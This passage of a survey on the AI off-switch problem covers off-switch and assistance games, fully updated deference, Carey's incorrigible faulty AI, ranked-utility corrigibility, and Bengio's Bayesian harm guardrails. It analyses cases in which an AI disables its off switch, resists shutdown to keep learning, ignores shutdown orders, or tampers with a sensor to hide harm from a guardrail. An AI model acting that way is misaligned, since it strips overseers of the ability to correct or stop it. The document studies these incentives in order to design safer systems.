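Here π′(U) is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, and a correction is any choice by the human that goes against the AI's best guess. The subtracted term is what the AI would lose if corrections were random, and the other term is what it gains because they depend on U. As the AI becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and so does the gain.

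Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell-curve assumption and allowed any pattern of human error. They found that the AI's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that U is at least zero, the average value of U when it is at least zero and when it is negative, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. The AI should prefer waiting to acting if the expected harm the human would prevent exceeds the expected benefit the human would wrongly block.

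An overcautious human overseer can give an AI a reason to disable its off switch, even if the overseer would stop every harmful action. In the example with a 20% chance of harm, suppose the overseer stops all the harmful actions but also blocks 60% of the good ones. Deferring to this overseer avoids an expected loss of 4 but gives up an expected gain of 4.8, so the AI does better by acting at once.

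Making the AI less certain might fix this, but it can also make the AI less useful to the human. In a variant where the AI first receives a noisy hint about U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Adding more doubt strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions available.

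The model also assumes that asking the human has no downside. With a 1% chance of harm, even a perfect overseer adds only 0.2 to the value of acting, so a delay that left the human 0.3 worse off would make the AI act alone. The model further assumes that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. With other sources, the AI might do best by disabling the switch, learning from those sources, and then deciding for itself.

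### Learning the preferences first

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the human first tells the AI some preferences. In the paper's running example, the human compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The AI uses the comparisons to estimate how much the human would like a new recipe, then makes it, keeps the old one, or lets the human decide. The earlier results still hold. The AI never has a reason to bypass a rational human, and it defers to an error-prone human only if it is still uncertain. If deferring carries a penalty, an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

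They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI received 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while AIs that approximated the full posterior sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not build AI systems with models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems might disable their off switches.

The simulation gives that conclusion limited support. An AI with a single estimate has nothing to learn by asking, so their theorem already guarantees that it will never defer to an error-prone human. They also count every decision not to ask as disabling the switch, although a system that acts without asking may still leave its switch enabled. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown separately. The human sends a shutdown command along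 with preferences about outcomes, and the AI can block or cause its own shutdown.

### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

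In one of their examples, an AI has some code that might delete unwanted files from a human's computer. The AI can see whether the code is of type A or type B, and the human can see which version of the operating system the computer has. All six combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
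| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to ask and for the human to say yes to version 2.0 and no otherwise. This plan has an average value of 1.

If the human can now see the whole version number, this better information makes the AI ask less often. The best plan is for the AI to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B. A human who knows this plan can infer from any question that the code is type B, and so refuses only when the version is 1.0. The average value rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. If the AI always asked, the average would be only 7/6, because the human could no longer tell the two types of code apart.

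Garber and colleagues show that giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. An AI that can report everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. But when the AI can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing it one more can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. The effects of information do not depend on clever coordination between the two players, since giving the human more information, or the AI less, can still make the AI defer less when the human draws no conclusions from the fact that the AI is asking.

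In the file example, the AI bypasses the human for the human's own benefit, and the human would have agreed to the plan in advance. The danger is that an overseer without the AI's information usually can't tell this AI from one that bypasses people because it has misjudged what they want. The paper also proves that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. An AI would be in that position if it had already learned its user's preferences and had better access to the facts than the user.

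### Building assistants this way

All these results describe what an ideal player would do, and computing ideal play is hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is rational. Even so, studies of assistance games continued to use tiny problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

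Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In the video game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks, a human and an AI assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

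PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built only about 7% of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

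The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AssistanceZero's neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, which amounts to an approximate posterior over goals. It also predicts the human's next action. A search procedure then uses both predictions to choose the assistant's next action. With a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's work from 200 block placements and removals to 158.

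To make the simulated human realistic, the team recorded 18 building sessions with five people. Models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted these people's actions poorly, and training with these models produced the worst assistants. A model that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning gave the best results. The same problem could arise in the off-switch game, where the AI's incentive to wait depends on how accurately it models human mistakes.

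The team then tested the assistant with 16 people, who each built the same house alone and with three different helpers. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for a real human expert. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When they broke one or two blocks it had placed wrongly, it often removed the other wrong ones itself, so it was using the correction as evidence about the goal.

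The advantage over imitation is less impressive than the scores make it look, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. The team didn't compare the assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because they found that method hard to apply to this game. The experiment shows that an AI can usefully track a huge number of possible goals, but it didn't include an off switch, so it doesn't show that such an AI would let people shut it down.

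Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. The moves would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge.

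Real conversations rarely come with a fixed list of possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) proposes that the assistant keep probabilities over goals written in plain language, and add or remove goals as the conversation goes on. Adding goals goes beyond conditionalization. Because the goals are in plain language, people can read what the assistant thinks they might want.

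In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who interact over many rounds while the human's preferences change. They give the first computationally efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for this setting. Over time, the average reward approaches or exceeds about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The 63% is a worst-case figure, so an assistant could do much better on ordinary tasks. But the assistant in this model sees the reward after every round, and a real assistant would seldom have such a reliable measure of how well it had served its user.

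Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of much easier assistance games, in which the human can reveal the goal with a single well-chosen action if the robot knows to interpret it as a hint. They demonstrate this with a simple block-building task. Removing the uncertainty so quickly makes it possible to compute the best strategy exactly. But a robot that is certain of the goal gains nothing by leaving the decision to the human, according to Corollary 1 of the off-switch game.

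## When the AI has finished learning: fully updated deference and wrong priors

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to the off-switch argument is known as the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that an AI may resist shutdown even while it is unsure of its goal, because it expects to learn the goal later and can act on that knowledge only if it is still running.

### Why an uncertain AI might still refuse

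Suppose an AI thinks that people have one of three goals, each equally likely. Fully achieving the right goal is worth 1, and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. If the AI picks a goal and pursues it, the expected value is about 0.33. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue their goal less skillfully than the AI could, but they know what the goal is. If they would achieve a value of 0.7, the AI does better by accepting shutdown.

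An attempt to switch the AI off is also evidence. If people try to switch it off after it has started on the first goal, it can infer that the first goal is wrong. Two goals remain, so a guess is now worth 0.5, still less than 0.7. So far the AI behaves as Russell hopes.

Yudkowsky adds another option, in which the AI prevents the shutdown, studies people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursues that goal. If the AI expects to identify the goal correctly 95% of the time, this plan is worth 0.95 and the AI resists. The value of information, which gave the AI a reason to defer in the original game, now gives it a reason to stay on, because shutdown would end its learning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this weakness themselves.

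Even before it has learned anything, the AI can calculate that staying on is worth 0.95, though it can't yet predict which of the three goals it will settle on. If its designers can predict that it will eventually want to run things without them, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too, and has reason to protect that future now.

One reader objected to the figure of 0.7 because people who switch off an AI usually mean to repair and restart it, so shutdown would leave them with a better AI. If the AI expects its successor to achieve 0.97, it should accept shutdown after all. But this requires the AI to trust people's next attempt more than its own ability to learn.

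Making the goal impossible to learn does not help. An AI that expects no further evidence will choose the plan with the highest average value across the goals it still considers possible. That average is a utility function that never changes, so the AI has the same reasons to protect itself as one with a fixed goal. A commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* does not find Yudkowsky's objection very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is something left to learn about it.

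The conditions for deference also conflict. The AI in the example accepts shutdown because it believes people would do well at whichever goal is right. If so, they must behave differently depending on the goal, and the AI can learn the goal by watching them. If they would do the same thing whatever the goal and still achieve 0.7, the AI could do it itself, probably better.

If one of the three goals is right, the AI's resistance is not harmful, because people are better off when it stays on and achieves 0.95. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a case where resistance is harmful. An AI believes that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It asks their favorite color, hears that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. Realizability has failed because the AI's options don't include what people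 actually want, and no further question about colors or stationery would reveal the mistake. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how easily an AI could end up with a wrong prior or a wrong model of what people want.

### An error that removes the reason to obey

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied what happens when a programmer makes one mistake in an assistance game. What the human wants depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows its value. The AI can take a cautious action or a risky one, and the human recommends which. In 10% of cases the AI's reward model contains a reversed sign, so that it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ:

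| Action | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, true value | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, as the faulty AI calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so learning more about θ can't change its choice. It also assumes that the human nearly always recommends the best action. Because it calculates that the risky action is always best, it treats any advice against that action as a rare mistake.

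In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and θ = 1. Each of these cases loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases contribute only 1.45, even if the AI chooses perfectly in all of them. The total is then −1.05, so the human would do better not to use the AI.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the AI has started on the risky course but before it does any damage. This makes no difference, because the faulty AI still expects at least 2 from continuing. The theorem about the value of deferring does not apply, because it assumes the AI has the correct posterior for what the human wants. This AI's posterior is wrong and will not converge on the truth.

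If the programmers instead hard-wire the AI to obey the shutdown order, the human can recommend the cautious action and order a shutdown whenever the AI ignores the advice. The 90% of AIs that are sound then produce a value of 1 and the faulty ones produce 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if a faulty AI can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the order takes effect, it will do so, and the loss of 2.5 returns.

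Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, the sound AI shuts itself down too and does nothing useful. Carey also tries utility indifference, which sets the reward equal to what the AI would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, such as being able to use the switch's hardware for something else.

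An AI could also test its model by checking how well it predicts the human's choices, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey describes an AI that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the human choose "the action" every time, scores itself as a perfect predictor, and then always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, this AI would ignore every shutdown order while its test showed no errors.

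The size of the loss depends on numbers that Carey chose. With the same payoffs, an error rate below about 6% would make even the AI without a switch worth using. But the faulty AI has no reason to obey at any error rate, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior or the reward model is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game if the AI also has no incentive to remove the module.

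### Telling preferences from mistakes

Carey's AI goes wrong because of a programming error, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can go wrong without one, because behavior alone does not reveal what people want.

They describe a person using a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior. Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every day, then switches it off and sleeps until eight. She may want to get up at six but give in to sleepiness. She could also want exactly what she does at every moment and carry it out perfectly, want nothing and act from habit, or want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time.

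All of these explanations predict the same behavior, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the theorem already assumes the AI can predict everything she will do. What she says she wants is also behavior, and the AI needs an assumption about when to believe it.

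The choice must therefore come from the prior, and a natural candidate is one that favors simple explanations, such as the universal prior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse. Her behavior can be worked out from any full explanation of it, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. The explanation that she wants exactly what she does is only a few bits longer than that description. The sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, and they argue that this takes more bits.

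Simplicity also does little to rule out the opposite of the right answer. If we reverse her goal in the sensible explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it works against whatever goal it has, the behavior stays the same. If these two reversals take three bits to describe, the original is only 8 times as probable as the reversed version under the universal prior. An AI choosing between these two explanations would have a credence of 1/9 that she wants the reverse of what she actually wants, and no observation would change it.

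*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. Their relative probability never changes, but that doesn't matter because a physicist can use either one. With preferences it matters a great deal, because an AI that serves one goal may be working against the other. Such an AI would always have some doubt about its goal, but since no evidence could resolve that doubt, the doubt would give it no lasting reason to defer.

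The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first theorem. The sensible explanation would be the shortest in a suitable programming language, but choosing that language requires already knowing which explanations are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. They think this is possible because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and so must already share such assumptions.

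### What the objection establishes

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces an exchange in which Russell replied to Yudkowsky. Russell wrote that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior of zero. He added that if the prior excludes the true goal but includes one that would give people 99.9% of what they want, the AI would probably still do far better for them than they could do on their own.

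Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that every learning rule anyone can now write down would leave it far from human values at that point. Russell's figure of 99.9% refers to the value people would actually get, so it assumes that the remaining error is harmless. A prior that leaves out just one thing people care about can produce a much worse result. According to the essay, the two men disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's case holds if this could not happen, and Yudkowsky's holds if it could.

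Ivan Vendrov defends goal uncertainty for cases where the AI's prior gives the true goal a probability above zero. If such an AI refuses to shut down, either it is right that shutdown would be worse for people, in which case they should be glad it refused, or it is mistaken. More capable AIs should make fewer such mistakes. Vendrov sees a danger that developers will select AIs more for getting things done than for having accurate beliefs. He attributes the rest of the problem to a misspecified prior, which he treats as a separate issue. A critic replied that the AI's starting rule partly determines what it counts as a mistake, so greater ability won't necessarily correct an error in that rule.

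Many researchers hope that corrigibility will spare them from writing a procedure that learns human values correctly from unlimited data. Paul Christiano, who made the original argument about the universal prior, thinks Yudkowsky's objection shows that goal uncertainty can't spare them this, but not that it is useless while data is still limited. As Christiano understands Russell, the hope is that the study of human thinking can advance alongside AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of that research. He also doubts that realistic uncertainty about human wishes would lead an AI to kill everyone, because people so obviously don't want that.

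Others think deference should end. One participant in the online debate argued that no rational agent could let people change its mind forever without concluding that they were confused. But he expects a good reasoner to stay open to correction when people have good grounds for it. If frightened people try to shut down an AI that had put the chance of this at one in a billion, the AI should suspect that the right hypothesis is missing from its list and look for new ones.

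Conditionalization alone does not include that last step, so designers would have to build it in. The AI must also find the event surprising. Carey's faulty AI expects the human to make occasional random errors, so it can dismiss a single shutdown order as one of them. An AI with a richer theory of human panic and bias could explain away a much longer series of protests.

### Putting obedience first

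Some designs don't rely on the AI's doubts about what people want. The off-switch result requires an AI that already aims to satisfy a human's preferences, which is hard to build, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for making any goal accept shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single goal with five utilities and weights them so heavily in favor of safety that success at the task can never outweigh disobedience. These weights, for example, satisfy his condition for deference:

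| Utility | Weight | Range of scores | Largest weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human's approval | 100 | −1 to 1 | 200 |
| Keep the off switch working | 80 | −1 to 0 | 80 |
| Make only true statements | 60 | −1 to 1 | 120 |
| Avoid irreversible effects | 50 | −1 to 0 | 50 |
| Do the task | 1 | −10 to 10 | 20 |

An AI that acts without approval loses 200 points. Its score for the off switch is already at the maximum while it waits, and the other three utilities could add at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190, so waiting is always better. The AI gets credit for waiting whatever it believes about human preferences, so learning those preferences does not weaken its reason to defer.

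The drawback of this protection is that the AI waits for approval even when the overseer is the toddler in the self-driving car. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so a perfectly obedient AI can still leave people worse off. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human vetoes every action that is worse in expectation than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

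Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the utilities and in planning. For a single decision, the probability of failure is at most the combined error times a constant that shrinks as the safety margins grow. In the example, the margin for deference is 200 − 190 = 10, so an error of 1 point adds 10 percentage points to the bound through that margin alone.

The theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score, and γ is how much the AI values a reward one round away compared with an immediate one. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed the weight on that utility, and M is more than four times that weight because the other three safety weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An AI that plans ahead would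 have a much higher γ, so the theorem does not cover it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues against giving obedience to shutdown orders a finite weight in an AI's utility function. Suppose that obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 and each unfinished task is worth up to 30. An AI with four tasks left could gain 120 by blocking the order. An infinite bonus would not work either, because every plan that obeyed would then have the same infinite value and the AI could not choose between them. The paper instead proposes a lexicographic utility, under which the AI compares plans first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers their value for the task only to break ties.

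A strict ranking works best when the AI knows what its actions will do. The paper notes that a top-priority rule against killing might forbid driving, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. According to the paper, the shutdown rule is easier to apply because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. A similar problem could arise over longer periods. An AI that always puts obeying future orders first might abandon its task to slightly improve the chance that its switch will work next year. The paper does not model decisions over time and leaves how to implement such a ranking to future work.

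With ranked utilities, designers must define waiting and the off switch correctly, rather than everything people value. Misspecification is still possible, and an AI that confused disabling the switch with waiting would fail, as in Carey's example of the two actions. But engineers could test for that error more easily than for one in a complete theory of human values.

### If there is no single utility function

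The same paper argues that assistance games should allow people to have incomplete preferences, meaning that a person may prefer neither of two options without considering them equally good. Suppose a job in another city scores 8 for career and 2 for family, while a job at home scores 3 and 7. Someone who gives career more than half the weight prefers the first job, and someone who gives it less prefers the second. A person whose weight on career moves slightly above and below half from day to day will reverse her choice if a questionnaire forces her to pick each time.

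An AI that assumes one fixed utility function will interpret these reversals as errors, and if it keeps only a single best estimate of her preferences, it will never defer to her. If she can answer that the options are incomparable, the AI no longer mistakes her for an error-prone judge, and deferring to her is never clearly worse than the alternatives. It may not be clearly better either, so the AI can be unable to rank deferring against the alternatives. Incomplete preferences give the AI a reason to consult people again, while the ranked utilities deal with the shutdown order itself.

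Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that this is enough. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, no utility function represents a person's values completely, so an assistance game starts from a false assumption. An AI that keeps several utilities must still choose one action. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, and Spizzirri argues that asking every time does not scale.

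If he is right, realizability fails for every prior over utility functions, since no utility function is the true one. That failure alone would not make the outcome catastrophic. A person who cannot rank liberty against equality can still rank a life with either above death, and an AI could learn from every one of her conflicting values that it should not kill her. Incomparability would then matter mainly in choices between acceptable options, where the AI would also lose less by stopping to ask.

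Spizzirri also argues that, over time, a widely used AI changes the world in ways that alter what people mean by their values. He imagines an assistant that has learned to seek its users' consent and later becomes so trusted that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but people might no longer count that as consent. He says the danger arises when a system stops revising its account of human values, and an AI that considers itself fully updated has stopped.

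## A Bayesian limit on harm: acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Assistance games and ranked utilities are both meant to build an AI that has its own reasons to behave safely. A guardrail checks an AI's proposed actions, whatever its reasons for them, and blocks any that seem too likely to cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), Bengio and colleagues ask how a guardrail could keep the real risk below a chosen limit when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) includes a related guardrail in the Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own.

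Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) that the risk of harm should be estimated each time an AI proposes to act, because testing the AI before release is not enough. Tests cover only some of the situations the AI will meet, and an AI that recognizes a test could behave well until the test ends.

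### A committee with one right member

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who each have a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. If the members average their estimates of an action's risk, the others can pull the average below the correct estimate. If they use the highest estimate instead, the true risk can't exceed it.

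Bengio gives a smaller example in his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot faces two doors, and two equally likely theories fit everything it has seen. On the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. On the second, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. A robot that picked one theory at random and acted on it would have a 25% chance of killing people, because it would go left if it picked the second theory while the first was true. A robot that considered both theories would go right.

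Real theories differ in plausibility, and a large enough list will contain one that predicts disaster for any action. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for ignoring implausible theories without ignoring the true one.

### Independent data

Suppose that three theories remain, and that they make these predictions about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
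|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.077. A guardrail that blocked actions only when this average was above 0.10 would allow the action, even though the risk is 0.90 if theory C is true.

The paper's first rule is to use the prediction of the theory with the highest product. Here that is theory C, so the estimate is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the action. By Proposition 3.3, if the data are independent draws from one source and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, then after some number of observations this estimate is never below the true risk.

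The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior once there is enough independent data. If another theory then has a higher product of posterior and predicted harm, it must predict more harm than the true theory, because its posterior is lower. If the true theory has the highest product, the estimate is exactly right.

The proposition doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so users can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet. It also doesn't cover an agent that learns from its own actions, since its observations depend on what it has already learned.

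### Data that change as the agent learns

If the data are not independent, the true theory may never have the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall to a tiny fraction of its prior. By Proposition 4.2, for any δ between 0 and 1, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

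The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, or 1 divided by that probability. Suppose the true theory gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, its only rival gives it 40%, and each theory starts with a probability of 1/2, so the inverse is 2. After heads, the true theory's probability rises to 2/3 and the inverse falls to 1.5. After tails, the probability falls to 1/4 and the inverse rises to 4. Weighted by the true theory's chances of heads and tails, the average inverse is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before the toss. Bengio and colleagues prove that the inverse never rises on average, whatever the theories are.

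They compare the reciprocal of the posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. With a prior of 0.01, the price starts at 100 and must reach 2,000 for the posterior to fall to 0.0005. If the chance of this were above 5%, an investor could buy at 100, wait to sell at 2,000, and make money on average. Since the price doesn't rise on average, the chance can't be above 5%.

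The guardrail can therefore ignore theories with very low posteriors and still be likely to keep the true one. It ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest and uses a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1 to decide which to keep. A theory belongs to the cautious set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts.

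In the example with α = 0.1, theory B qualifies because 0.25 exceeds 0.1 × 0.95, but theory C does not, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1, so the estimate is B's prediction of 0.10. With α = 0.05, theory C just qualifies and the estimate rises to 0.90.

By Proposition 4.4, if α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the cautious set at every step. This follows from Proposition 4.2, because the true theory's posterior stays above α and the combined posterior it is compared with is at most 1. By Proposition 4.5, the highest prediction in a set containing the true theory is at least as high as the true theory's prediction. The guarantee covers every step and every action the agent might propose.

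The paper also gives a bound that doesn't need the cautious set. This bound is the highest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, with a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.045/0.0005 = 90, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The cautious set gives much tighter limits, but it is much harder to compute than the posterior alone.

### What the guarantee costs

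For 95% confidence and a prior of 0.01 on the true theory, α must be below 0.0005. The set then includes all three theories in the example and any theory with a posterior of 0.0006. If a theory with that posterior predicts a 50% chance of harm, the guardrail's estimate is at least 50%, although the theory adds only 0.0003 to the average. When the leading theory has half the credence, the set can contain nearly 1,400 theories. A high enough predicted chance of harm from any one of them blocks an action, so the guardrail might allow very few actions.

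Designers also don't know the true theory's prior, because they don't know which theory is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which introduced this kind of set, recommends an α a few orders of magnitude below that prior and acknowledges that designers will have to estimate it. Under the universal prior, the requirement can't be met in practice as it stands, because a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of about 10^−301, and α would have to be smaller still.

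If the prior is sound, there is a case for using the average. Of many actions rated at 7.7%, about 7.7% will cause harm, and designers can combine that figure with the size of the harm and the value of the action to calculate expected utility. The cautious set is more attractive if the designers distrust their prior, or if a single harmful action would be catastrophic.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and random noise shifts each reward up or down. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible lists, updates after each reward, and tends to choose the arms with the highest expected reward.

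The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the expected average reward of the best arm. Seeking reward therefore conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

For comparison, they included a guardrail that was given the true list to calculate the risk. It had almost no explosions when its risk limit was low, but many when it allowed a 10% risk per step. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk to the same figure. If every step carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%.

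The guardrail that used the average prediction had no explosions at low limits. At higher limits it had many, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. With α close to 0, the cautious-set guardrail rejected almost everything, so it had few explosions and earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The product rule from Proposition 3.3 was about as strict as a cautious set with a low α, even though the data were not independent.

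The experiment doesn't show that a cautious set is better than the average, but its setup was unusually favorable to the average. The researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the prior was exactly right. A designer with such a prior would have little reason to distrust the average. The experiment didn't test what happens when the prior is badly wrong.

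It also shows that a useful α can be far from one for which the theorem gives a strong guarantee. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and for any α above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. With a large α, however, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and most of its overestimates were for safer arms, where they gave less protection.

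### When the records miss the harm

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm will occur and another that predicts when the records will show it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and their relative credence stays at its prior value.

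Suppose the theory about records has a credence of 0.9 and the theory about real harm has 0.1. The agent proposes to disable a sensor and then do something dangerous. The theory about real harm predicts harm with probability 0.95, while the theory about records gives only a 0.01 probability that harm will appear. The credence-weighted average is 0.104. A cautious set with α = 0.05 contains both theories, so the cautious estimate is 0.95.

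If the agent goes ahead and the sensor records nothing, that counts as strong evidence against the theory about real harm. Its credence drops from 10% to about 0.6%, which removes it from the set, and the guardrail then treats unrecorded harm as no harm. The guardrail therefore has to block the first act of tampering. The paper shows that with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the records first fail. If the theory about real harm counts tampering itself as harmful, the guardrail can block that first attempt. An average gives no such assurance, because accurate records don't favor the right theory.

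### Theories missing from the list

All these bounds assume realizability. Without it, credence can settle on a false theory that underestimates the risk, as in the earlier example of a coin whose true bias was not on the list. More pessimistic theories then drop out of the cautious set, so even the highest remaining prediction can be too low.

Even if the set doesn't contain the true theory, the guardrail could still be safe for a single action if another theory in the set predicted at least as much harm as the true one. But no theorem guarantees that any of the false theories will do so.

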